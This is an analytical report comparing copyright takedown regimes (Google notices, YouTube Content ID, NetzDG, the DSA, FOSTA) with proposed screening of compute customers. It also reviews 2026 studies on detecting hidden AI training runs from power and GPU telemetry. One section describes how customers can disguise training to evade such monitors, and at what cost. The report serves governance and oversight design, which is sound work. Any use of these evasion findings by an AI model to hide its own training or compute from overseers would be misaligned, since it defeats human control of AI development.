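Some companies send copies of the takedown notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive. Lumen gave Urban and colleagues its notices from May to October 2013. These 288,675 notices contained more than 108 million requests, since a single notice can list hundreds of links. The researchers randomly sampled 1,826 of the requests.

They and a team of law students then compared the work each sender wanted to protect with the material the sender wanted removed. They noted whether the two matched, whether the request contained the information section 512 requires, and whether the user might have a defense. The main defense is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission, for example for teaching or parody. The team could identify doubtful requests but usually couldn't tell how a court would have ruled.

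When the researchers were unsure, they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. In 26 percent of cases, they could not examine the material, usually because it was no longer online, and they treated these requests as valid unless something else was wrong. The archive also lacked some requests that Google had refused. The true share of doubtful requests was therefore probably higher than they found.

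| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The material was hard to locate, usually because the link led to a page listing many works | 10.6% |
| The user might have a fair use defense | 7.3% |
| The sender didn't identify the work it wanted to protect | 4.6% |
| The material clearly didn't match the work | 4.2% |
| The complaint seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark | 2.3% |
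| **Any reason to question the request** | **28.4%** |

Some requests had several problems. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version, puts the total slightly higher, at 31 percent.

The problems vary in seriousness. A sender who links to a page of search results instead of a single file is being sloppy, but may still be pursuing a real pirate. The mismatches are errors. If 4.2 percent of all the requests were mismatched, senders made about 4.5 million of these errors in six months. Urban and colleagues estimate a range of 2 million to 7 million.

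Software probably generated all of the requests in the sample, and careless keyword searches explain many of the mismatches. One request to protect songs by the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Another, on behalf of the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Some senders also relied on old information. The anti-piracy company MarkMonitor/DtecNet sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had shut down at least eight months earlier.

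A compute provider that screens customers against a government list with software could make both kinds of mistake. It might confuse a startup with a blacklisted company that has a similar name, or refuse a company because an outdated record lists a Chinese parent that has since sold it. A person could often catch these errors in a few minutes. Google would have needed about 1,800 full-time employees to read every request in the archive at one minute each, but a provider with 100 large customers could have one employee review every match.

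### How Google handled doubtful requests

The sample shows what senders asked Google to remove, but not which requests Google granted. Google reported granting 97.5 percent of requests overall. If that rate held for the sample, Google would have granted about 91 percent of the doubtful requests even if every request it refused was doubtful.

This fits the theory that a company removes material when it is unsure, but it could also mean that nobody reviewed the requests. Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid* quotes Karaganis describing "notice sending robots talking to notice receiving robots". An automated system that approves every properly completed form will approve many mistaken requests, whether or not the company running it fears a lawsuit.

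More than 95 percent of the requests came through a Google program for trusted senders, which is supposed to admit those with a record of accuracy. Urban and colleagues cite earlier research by Daniel Seng that casts some doubt on whether it does. Google granted an average of 96.2 percent of trusted senders' requests, slightly less than its overall rate, and granted less than 86 percent for three of those senders.

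Compute providers will probably also trust some sources more than others, especially government agencies. They could track how often each source's tips prove correct, and investigate its tips more thoroughly if it has often been wrong. A provider that receives only two or three tips a year would learn little from its own record, so providers would need to pool their records or get this information from a regulator.

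### One person who sent half the requests

Urban and colleagues also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search from the same archive. Individuals and small businesses sent most of these, usually without hiring an agent. They often targeted social media posts, personal websites and blogs, whereas the professional senders in the first sample had mostly targeted file-sharing sites. The researchers questioned 70.2 percent of the Image Search requests.

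However, one person in Sweden had sent 52.9 percent of the requests in the sample. Urban and colleagues call her by the pseudonym Ella Miller. She was in a dispute over modeling photographs, and most of her requests targeted written posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. None of her requests was a genuine copyright complaint. Without them, the questionable share falls to 36.8 percent, or about 300 of the remaining 816 requests.

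The 70.2 percent figure describes the requests Google had to handle, while 36.8 percent better reflects what other senders did. But six of those other senders accounted for more than half of the remaining requests, so even the lower figure depends heavily on a few of them.

Individuals also made different mistakes from the professionals. Excluding Miller, 15.1 percent of the image requests seemed to concern something other than copyright, and 11.6 percent raised a possible fair use defense. Only 2.9 percent failed to identify the targeted material properly. These senders generally knew what they wanted removed but often misunderstood their rights under copyright law. The professionals' software completed the legal formalities correctly but sometimes identified the wrong file.

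Compute providers could receive both kinds of complaint. A data company might supply an automated list of suspicious customers that misidentifies some of them. A former employee might correctly name a customer and describe its work, but wrongly believe that the work is illegal. The provider should check who the customer is in the first case and what the law says in the second. It also shouldn't treat repeated complaints as proof, since a rival can send 50 tips about the same startup.

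### Criticism of the Google sample

Madigan and Hartline, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, object that requests to Google Web Search made up 99.8 percent of the archive. They argue that a study of one search engine can't justify changing the law for every company that hosts users' material. Removing a search result leaves the page online, and Google usually has no customer to notify, since it found the page by itself.

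Urban and colleagues conceded most of this in the original study, writing that their results can't be extrapolated to all takedown notices but do cover an important part of the system. They also interviewed other companies to partly fill the gap, and found that most still received few notices and had people review them. The 28.4 percent figure is therefore an estimate of the error rate in mass complaints to a huge search engine. It would be a poor guess for a small web host, and a worse one for a compute provider.

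Madigan and Hartline also argue that many of the "questionable" requests were fine. They say that a remix isn't automatically fair use, and that Google must have been able to locate most of the material because it granted 97.5 percent of requests. They are right about fair use, which Urban and colleagues did not fully analyze. Their point about Google is weaker, because Google can remove a link without checking whether the page behind it contains anything illegal. It also doesn't justify the mismatches, because granting a request about the wrong film doesn't make the request correct.

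Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners* points out that Google helped pay for the research by Urban and colleagues. They disclosed this and said that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. They also cited the notices they used as examples, so readers can check those.

The same critique objects that the study counts clerical errors together with abuse, which is a good reason to look at the separate categories instead of the total. Its suggestion that the researchers should have drawn a new image sample after finding so many requests from Miller is less convincing. She had sent nearly a million requests to Google's services in six months, thousands of them about Image Search, so another random sample would almost certainly have included many of hers too.

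Urban and colleagues studied only material that somebody had complained about, so they could not estimate how much infringement went unreported. If a government copied this method and audited only the customers a compute provider refused, it would miss those the provider should have refused but didn't, and a provider could do well in the audit by refusing almost nobody.

### Complaints before automation

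In 2006, Urban and Laura Quilter published a study of the archive's notices from January 2002 to August 2005. There were only 876, so they read them all. According to Urban and colleagues, nearly 10 percent failed to meet the legal requirements, and another 31 percent raised serious questions about the copyright claim. People wrote and reviewed most of those notices, so automation did not cause the doubtful complaints.

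Automation allowed senders to make far more takedown requests. Erickson and Kretschmer report that Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005. In 2025, Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many were for pages that Google had never indexed. Most of the recent increase came from the anti-piracy company Link-Busters, one of the senders that Urban and colleagues found reporting dead websites in 2013.

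A few senders often account for most complaints. Erickson and Kretschmer report that Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, studying takedowns in Israel, found that a single sender sent 65 percent of the notices in their sample. An error in one large sender's software can therefore affect a large share of removals. Compute would face a similar risk if most providers bought their ownership data from the same company. Those providers might then all refuse a startup wrongly listed as Chinese-owned.

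### YouTube's 2.5 billion automated claims

Copyright owners who send notices to Google have to find the material themselves. On YouTube, a filter called Content ID finds most of this material by matching videos against recordings that approved owners supply. For each match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf, and the owner can block the video, take its advertising revenue or just track it.

Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarizes YouTube's latest transparency report. Only 4,454 copyright owners used the system, but they accounted for more than 99 percent of copyright actions on YouTube. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75 percent of their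 appeals.

Uploaders therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims at the first stage, or roughly 0.35 percent of the total. The other 99.65 percent could still include many mistakes, because two filters with very different error rates can produce the same number of disputes. Suppose each filter makes 1,000 claims. One makes five mistakes, and all five uploaders object. The other makes 100 mistakes, and only five uploaders object. Both companies would report that users disputed 0.5 percent of claims and were right every time.

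The outcomes of disputes aren't reliable evidence of accuracy either. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant reviews the dispute and has 30 days to decide whether to release the claim, which expires if the claimant doesn't reply. An uploader may therefore win because the claimant didn't reply, or lose because the claimant upheld its own mistake. Very few cases reach anyone independent. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner had to sue to keep the video offline, and owners sued in fewer than 1 percent of them.

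Many uploaders have little reason to object to a Content ID claim. Copyright owners choose to collect advertising revenue in more than 90 percent of claims, so the video usually stays online. Someone who never expected to earn money from a family video loses nothing. Uploaders have more reason to object to a removal, because it takes the whole video offline. They objected to 9.9 percent of the removals that people requested through YouTube's standard web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims.

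The quality of the requests may also explain part of that difference. Anyone can use the web form, and YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6 percent of the requests received through it in 2025 involved a false claim of ownership. YouTube says the rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for its other copyright tools. Within Content ID, manual claims in 2024 were about twice as likely to be disputed as automated ones (1.13 versus 0.54 percent), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

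The digital-rights group EFF adds that unhappy users can't easily leave in protest, because many of them have no real alternative to YouTube. Large compute customers can more easily threaten to leave, at least when other providers have spare chips.

Erickson and Kretschmer looked for over-removal by tracking 1,839 parodies of music videos uploaded in 2012. Over four years, 40.8 percent disappeared, and copyright notices accounted for 32.9 percent of those removals. Copyright law protects many parodies but not all, so these figures suggest that some lawful videos disappeared, but they don't show how many.

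### How to audit a compute provider

A compute customer that loses access to chips has far more at stake than a hobbyist who loses a few cents of advertising revenue, so it is more likely to object. But it can object only if it knows what happened. If a provider tells rejected applicants that it has no capacity, few will suspect that they failed an ownership check. The provider could then report almost no appeals, even if many of its refusals were mistaken.

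A regulator would learn more by drawing a random sample of refusals and rechecking each one, much as Urban and colleagues did with takedown requests. If it rechecked 200 refusals across the industry and found that 30 of the customers were lawful, it would estimate an error rate of 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The regulator should also recheck a sample of accepted customers to see how many violators the providers missed. That sample might have to be much larger, because violators are probably rare.

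This would work only if providers recorded their refusals and the reasons for them. The EU's Digital Services Act creates a similar record for online content. It requires hosts to give users reasons when they restrict their material or accounts, and online platforms above a certain size must send these explanations to a public database. Companies must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The database makes it possible to study decisions that nobody appealed, but each entry contains the company's own account without the original post, so an outsider often can't tell whether the decision was right. A database of compute refusals would have the same weakness unless auditors could see the customer's documents, which would have to stay confidential.

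### Reporting users to the authorities

A duty to report suspicious training runs would most closely resemble the US duty to report child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires an internet company that learns of apparent abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and makes the reports available to the police. The law penalizes companies that knowingly fail to report, but doesn't require them to search for the material. Many large companies search anyway, and the center has received tens of millions of reports in a single year.

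Much of this searching works like Content ID, by comparing users' files with images that people have already identified as abuse. New images are harder to classify, because the software has to rely on what a picture shows and may have no information about why someone took it. In 2022, The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google reported him and closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

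Large training runs are more like the new images than the known ones, because there is no library of illegal runs for software to compare them with. They are also harder to judge, because their legality depends on the customer's identity and license.

Reports are also less useful when nobody at the company has looked at the evidence. US appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. A compute provider's report should say whether a person reviewed the case, and separate what the provider measured, such as the number of chips, from what it suspects. Officials should also tell the provider when they clear a customer, and the law should say whether the provider must then restore access, because a startup could otherwise be cleared and still be unable to get its chips back.

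## Technical tests of whether a provider can recognize a large training run

Providers have no library of illegal training runs to match against, so a provider that doesn't read its customers' code has to infer what they are doing from outside signals, such as power use and network traffic. Engineers call this workload classification. Tests published in 2026 were at least 97 percent accurate, but a provider that screened thousands of customers with such a test would still flag far more lawful customers than violators.

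### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers, large and small, and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers hold different amounts of four kinds of information:

- Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Every provider has these, and customers can hardly falsify them.
- Measurements of a whole cluster include its power use and the traffic between its machines. Providers already collect them for maintenance.
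- Measurements of each machine show how busy its chips and memory are. Some providers collect these.
- The customer's code, data and settings would reveal the most, but providers normally can't inspect them.

A provider can rule out most customers from billing records alone, without knowing what their chips were doing. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives the most computation a customer could have done. For example, 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a month at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

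For a larger customer, the ceiling isn't enough to tell whether a large training run is under way, because the same 10,000 chips could train one large model, train 50 small ones or run a chatbot. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out by its tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant activity, regular patterns of traffic between chips and limited traffic with the internet. A chatbot is busier at some hours than others and constantly exchanges data with the internet. But a company that uses a model to summarize millions of stored documents could also keep its chips steadily busy with little outside traffic.

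Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining measurements with questions. The provider would list the groups of chips large enough for frontier training, record examples of different jobs on them, and use those examples to set its rules. It would then ask each customer renting such a group what the chips are for, compare the answer with the measurements, and investigate any apparent mismatch.

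### From cooperative users to deliberate disguise

To build a classifier, researchers record many jobs whose type they know. They reduce each recording to a few dozen numbers, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. A program learns which combinations of numbers go with which type of job, and the researchers then test it on recordings they held back. Most of the studies below use a random forest, a collection of several hundred simple decision trees that vote on the answer.

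Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95 percent accuracy on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 jobs. They say it distinguishes AI jobs across ten model designs, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it identifies AI training. The difference matters because a classifier that can tell one design from another can't necessarily tell whether a model is being trained or used.

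Heim and colleagues also doubted that the result would hold in a commercial data center. Researchers had run most of the labeled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and probably with unusually uniform software. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification as still unsolved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described several ways of distinguishing training from use as speculative and warned that many of them looked easy to fool.

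Four tests in 2026 produced much better evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. In the table, "inference" means running a finished model.

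| Test | What the researchers measured | Work they compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each chip, once a second, on nine chip models | 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other computing | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one H200 chip, in 930 five-second recordings | Training and inference with 17 language models, and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy on models left out of the classifier's examples |
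| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a facility, in five-minute recordings | One dominant training run or inference job, with smaller jobs in the background | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one H200 over 23.4 hours | Declared inference and idling, and undeclared training | All 188 hidden episodes of training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

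### Telling training from large-scale use

Training and inference look different because the chips do different work. During inference, they only process an input and produce an output. During training, they also calculate how to correct the model, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the output, and then update its parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update was the easiest part to recognize, because it briefly lowers the chip's power use. In a large cluster, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole facility's power use rises and falls about once a second.

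The tests are less convincing about large runs. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of their multi-chip training jobs, but a frontier run uses thousands of times as many chips. Kimpson and colleagues modeled a full facility but didn't measure one. They based the training half of their model on published measurements, but they designed the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real data, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate is the less certain of their two figures.

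They also list lawful work that could set off their detector. Bulk inference, servers that only process users' prompts, and some programs unrelated to AI can all repeat the same steps in a regular rhythm. A chip's power controls can also produce a rhythm. A provider could learn to ignore the known rhythms of its equipment, but a customer's unusual lawful job might trigger an alarm every time it ran.

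New hardware causes errors too. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one type of data center chip and tested it on another, it was right more than 90 percent of the time, but its error rate was still much higher than the 1.8 percent on familiar chips. A neocloud that attracts customers by offering the newest chips would have the fewest recordings to train a classifier on. It might need to borrow recordings from larger competitors, which Heim and colleagues suggest doing through shared datasets.

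Collecting the signals is comparatively easy. The chip readings Rahman and Tajdari used don't measurably slow the customer's job, whereas a more detailed tool in an earlier study added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running times. A provider can trust the chip readings when it controls the machine's operating system, but some providers rent out whole machines and let the customer control the operating system. The customer could then tamper with the readings. A power meter outside the machine would avoid that problem, and an inspector could use one to check a company that trains models in its own data center.

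Customers can also disguise how their work looks from outside. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on 20 families of disguise, each time leaving that family out of its training examples. Average accuracy was 92 percent, but it fell below 90 percent for five families and to 43 percent in the hardest case. However, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's test. Kimpson and colleagues found one disguise that escaped a full day of monitoring in 13 percent of runs, but in small-scale training it needed 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

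Those costs would put off a startup that competes on price, but a state-funded customer might accept them. If the provider responds by making its classifier more sensitive, it will wrongly flag more lawful customers. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want a sensitive setting and a provider to choose a less sensitive one to avoid bothering good customers. A large fine for missed violations could push the provider toward the regulator's choice.

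### Checking what a customer has declared

Kimpson's approach works like a copyright filter in reverse. It uses a library of permitted jobs, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector first records the permitted jobs on the customer's chips, and a program later flags anything that looks different.

That makes the check hard to fool, but it can also flag legitimate work that is missing from its recorded examples. When Kimpson left out examples of prompt processing, the program flagged every recording of it, even though prompt processing is part of ordinary inference. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. A startup that launched a new product without telling its provider could therefore look like a violator the same day. The check suits a customer who runs one stable service much better than a university group that tries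 something new each week.

At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much lower or several times higher, since Kimpson observed only one false alarm, on one chip running a small model. A provider would have to combine the signals from many chips before contacting anybody.

### Telling a recommender from a language model

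Under the remote access rule, a provider instead needs to know whether a Chinese customer's chips are running a commercial recommender system, which the rule exempts. The provider gains little by proving that the customer is only running an advanced model rather than training one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to limit computing power for both.

None of the 2026 tests lists recommender systems among its jobs. Rahman and Tajdari included language models, image classification, speech recognition, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Gargiulo and Kulp's AI jobs were all language models. If an online shop trained a recommender on its sales records, the classifiers in these tests would probably label the job as training, which would be correct but wouldn't help a provider apply the exemption.

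Recommenders and language models may well produce different signals, because many recommenders look up users and products in enormous tables, which strains a chip's memory more and its arithmetic less than a language model does. The MIT result suggests that classifiers can learn such differences. But some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models, and a shop may use a language model to write its recommendations. In that case, even a perfect measurement of the hardware wouldn't settle whether the exemption applies.

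Until somebody tests this, a provider would do better to ask for evidence of the customer's product and compare the size of the rental with the size of the customer's business. It could also put the exempt work on separate machines and record that work's normal pattern, as in Kimpson's test. The retailer would have to accept an inquiry whenever it changed its software. A cautious provider might instead refuse to apply the exemption and count every chip toward the limit, which would turn away the retailers the exemption is meant to protect.

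### Why an accurate classifier flags so many lawful customers

Accuracy figures are misleading when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's customers are training large models without permission, and a classifier detects 99 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

If the provider has 10,000 customers, it will flag the 10 violators and about 100 lawful customers, so only 9 percent of its flags will be correct. If it first uses billing records to exclude customers too small to train a large model, and 300 remain, the same classifier will wrongly flag about three. Then 77 percent of its flags will be correct.

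| Classifier | Lawful customers flagged out of 10,000 customers | Share of flags that are correct | Lawful customers flagged out of 300 customers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9% | 3 | 77% |
| 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms, the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured | 306 | 3% | 9 | 53% |
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 500 | 2% | 15 | 40% |

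Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier labeled a run as training, it was correct 97 percent of the time. That figure won't hold for real customers, because it depends on the share of runs that are training, which was 62 percent in their study.

The calculation for 300 customers is still too optimistic, because it assumes that lawful customers aren't training anything. Suppose 100 of the 290 lawful customers are training models with permission, or models too small to need it. The classifier recognizes 99 of them and mistakes about two of the other 190 for training. The provider then flags 101 lawful customers and 10 violators, so again only 9 percent of its flags are correct. To do better, it needs to know which customers have permission and how large each run is. A government that wants providers to look for illegal training should give them an up-to-date register of approved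 runs, which would clear many lawful customers in minutes.

Repeating the test produces more false alarms. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a facility that never trains anything would set off about three alarms a day. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues combine a whole day's recordings and aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for each day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, they got three false alarms. At the intended rate, a provider that applied the daily test to 290 lawful customers would wrongly flag one of them every three or four days on average.

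Those alarms might not be spread evenly across customers. Random noise would rarely flag any one customer, but if the normal pattern of activity in a particular lawful job triggered the alarms, the same few customers would be flagged repeatedly, and a provider might ask them to leave rather than keep investigating. It should instead record why it cleared a customer and look again only when the customer's work changes.

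These error rates are tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call, but much too high if it triggers an automatic shutdown, which could stop a lawful job that had been running for weeks.

### How much training the legal limit allows

The remote access rule's limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The January rule on sales to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) places the newer H200 below 21,000 TPP, so the limit equals at least 571 H200s.

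An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 760 of them would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 a second at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the table shows how long a run would take at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The larger total in the table, 10^26 operations, is the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run.

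| H100 chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1.05 years | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 33,000 | 9 days | 89 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times without changing the TPP. Estimates also vary with the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues calculate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 percent of top speed, while the speed assumed here gives about 38,000.

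The legal limit makes more sense for running models. A language model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, needs roughly 140 billion operations to produce each token, or piece of a word. Even at 10 percent of top speed, 760 H100s could produce about 540,000 tokens a second, enough to serve some 27,000 people simultaneously at 20 tokens a second each. A provider that checked such a chatbot business for signs of frontier training would usually find none.

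### Spread-out training and the growth of inference

A limit on the number of chips at one site works best when training has to happen in one place. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results, so distant data centers can train the same model together. Each operator may then see only a medium-sized job.

The rule partly addresses this by adding together linked data centers, and Morrison Foerster notes that digital links count. That covers one company's network of sites fairly well, but it less clearly covers two unrelated providers with the same customer.

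Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer is computing as well as its running total, because a customer that moves between providers could stay below each provider's limit on the total. They also want providers to standardize and combine their reports. Without shared records, each provider would see only a small training run, which is usually lawful, even if its classifier were perfect.

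Thresholds based on training also miss a growing share of what makes AI systems capable. Many newer models work through a problem at length before answering, so a customer can get better results by using more computing on each question, without training a larger model. Training now also includes long stretches of inference, in which a model attempts many problems so that developers can reward the successful attempts. A provider that measured a project during one of these stretches might conclude that the customer was just running a chatbot.

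The remote access rule avoids the problem of telling training from inference by counting the chips used for either. A threshold on total training operations requires the provider to decide which operations belonged to training. If the provider counts every operation instead, a popular chatbot will eventually pass any fixed total. A chatbot running on 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed would pass 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

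## Comparisons of legal regimes with different safe harbors

Any check a compute provider uses will sometimes flag a lawful customer. The law then largely determines whether the provider investigates or just cuts the customer off, and whether the customer has any recourse. Web hosts have worked under several very different sets of rules, so their experience offers some evidence about which rules protect lawful users.

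| Law | What triggers the duty | Penalty for doing too little | Remedy for a user who loses lawful material | Evidence on removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 230 (1996) | Nothing | None for most claims | None in the statute, which also protects the company's decision to remove | Companies remove much material by choice, but can refuse even when a court has found it defamatory |
| US section 512 (1998) | A valid copyright notice | Loss of the safe harbor | Counter-notice | Urban and colleagues questioned 28.4% of requests in a sample that mostly went to Google |
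| Germany's NetzDG (2017–2024) | A complaint about content that breaks listed criminal laws | Fines of up to €50 million | None at first; an internal review from 2021 | Large platforms rejected most complaints in early 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | A notice or other knowledge of illegal content | Loss of the liability exemption, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Reasons, an internal complaint, an outside dispute body and the courts | Outside bodies have reversed many of the decisions users brought to them |

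Comparing removal rates across these laws is risky because the laws cover different kinds of content, and large platforms usually apply their own worldwide rules before they consider national law. The details of how each law worked are more informative.

### Immunity that also protects checking

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Congress responded with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies from most claims over what their users say. Van Hoboken and Keller note that the section also protects decisions to remove content, including lawful speech. The main exceptions are intellectual property, federal crimes and, since 2018, sex trafficking.

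Section 230 therefore leaves it to the company to avoid both kinds of mistake. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a court order to remove defamatory reviews from Yelp, but the California Supreme Court held that Yelp didn't have to obey it. Section 230 would also leave a user without a remedy if Yelp deleted their lawful review.

European hosts faced Prodigy's problem for longer than American hosts did. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host lost its protection once it knew about illegal content, and van Hoboken and Keller report that courts denied protection to hosts that were too "active" in handling users' material. The Digital Services Act now provides that a company doesn't lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith.

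Full immunity would remove most of the legal pressure on compute providers to check customers, and a secret training run does little harm to the provider itself. But protection for good-faith checking would be useful even without full immunity. Without that protection, a provider that investigates a customer and misses something could be worse off than one that never looked.

### Germany's deadlines and fines

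Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, they had to remove "manifestly unlawful" material within 24 hours and most other unlawful material within seven days. The law set no fine for removing lawful posts, so Hamdani's theory would predict a lot of over-removal.

The platforms' first reports under Germany's NetzDG don't clearly show over-removal. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, report that in the first half of 2018 YouTube received complaints about 214,827 items and removed 27 percent of them. Twitter removed 11 percent of 264,818, and Facebook removed 21 percent of only 1,704. Google, by comparison, granted 97.5 percent of copyright requests in the period Urban and colleagues studied.

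One likely reason is that the fines were for systematic failures in handling complaints, so a single wrong decision was unlikely to be expensive. Another is that ordinary users sent many of the complaints, and people often report posts that are offensive but legal. A rejection rate also can't show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, a later study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2024), found that 99.7 percent of the deleted comments it collected from German Facebook pages were lawful. This figure doesn't measure the effect of NetzDG, because platforms and page owners can delete lawful comments under their own rules, and users can delete their own comments.

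A simpler explanation for Facebook's tiny number of complaints is that its NetzDG form was hard to find and separate from its usual button for reporting posts. In 2019, Germany fined Facebook €2 million for leaving complaints out of its published figures. If regulators judged compute providers by the number of suspicious customers they reported, a provider could similarly look good by making its reporting channel hard to use.

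Fining a provider for a bad screening system rather than for a single mistake would make it less wary of lawful customers. But a government may find this unacceptable for compute, because missing one customer with 10,000 chips could matter far more than missing one post.

German users gained better protection from contract law. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook had to tell users when it removed a post, and had to warn them before suspending an account, explain why and let them reply. This distinction between removing a post and suspending an account suits compute well, because suspending a customer can destroy weeks of work, while waiting a day for the customer's reply will often do little harm.

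### Reasons and outside appeals in the European Union

The Digital Services Act extends these protections. Besides receiving reasons for a restriction, users of all but small platforms have at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't let software alone decide the complaint. They can also go to a certified outside body, usually for free or a small fee, and the platform pays the body's fees unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

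These dispute-settlement bodies resemble the outside judge that improved results in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game, except that they can't force a platform to comply. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that it had reversed the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 cases. That share doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which cases to bring and the center rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content.

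The public database of reasons has been less useful than its size suggests. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. It found that the platforms filled in the records inconsistently and that some of X's data looked doubtful. A database of compute refusals would be far smaller, so a regulator could realistically check its entries against the underlying documents.

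European compute customers probably can't rely on the Act itself. It treats cloud companies as hosts, but requires them to give reasons only when they restrict a customer because of information the customer supplied, such as an illegal file. A provider that drops a startup because of who owns it probably wouldn't have to give reasons.

### FOSTA and the withdrawal of immunity

In 2018, Congress removed part of section 230's protection through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law let states prosecute websites and let victims sue them in more sex-trafficking cases. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

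Websites reacted before the law took effect. Craigslist closed its US personal ads two days after the Senate passed the bill, explaining that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't risk its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week. Pounced.org, a small dating site run by volunteers, also closed. Most users of Craigslist's personal ads were doing nothing illegal, but the ads were free, so Craigslist lost little revenue by closing the whole section.

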